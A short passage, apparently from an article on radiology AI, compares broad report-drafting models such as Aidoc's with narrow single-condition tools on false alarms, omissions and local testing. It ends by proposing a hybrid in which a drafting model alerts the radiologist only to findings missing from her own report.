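One broad product is also simpler to install than a dozen narrow ones, and it may raise fewer false alarms. In the study behind Aidoc's January clearance, the product averaged 98% specificity across the 11 new conditions. Eleven separate tools with 95% specificity would raise two and a half times as many false alarms, but a narrow tool that reached 98% would do just as well for its own condition.

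It is clearer what a narrow tool leaves out. A full draft reads like a finished report, so if it doesn't mention the pancreas, a doctor can easily assume the pancreas is normal. A hospital can also test a narrow tool thoroughly on its own patients, while an update to a broad model could change its performance on every finding at once, including diseases so rare that the hospital has only a few cases to test it on.

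Hospitals could combine the two designs. A drafting model could write a report in the background while the radiologist writes her own, then alert her only to findings that are missing from hers. This wouldn't save her any writing time, but each alert would give her one specific claim to check.
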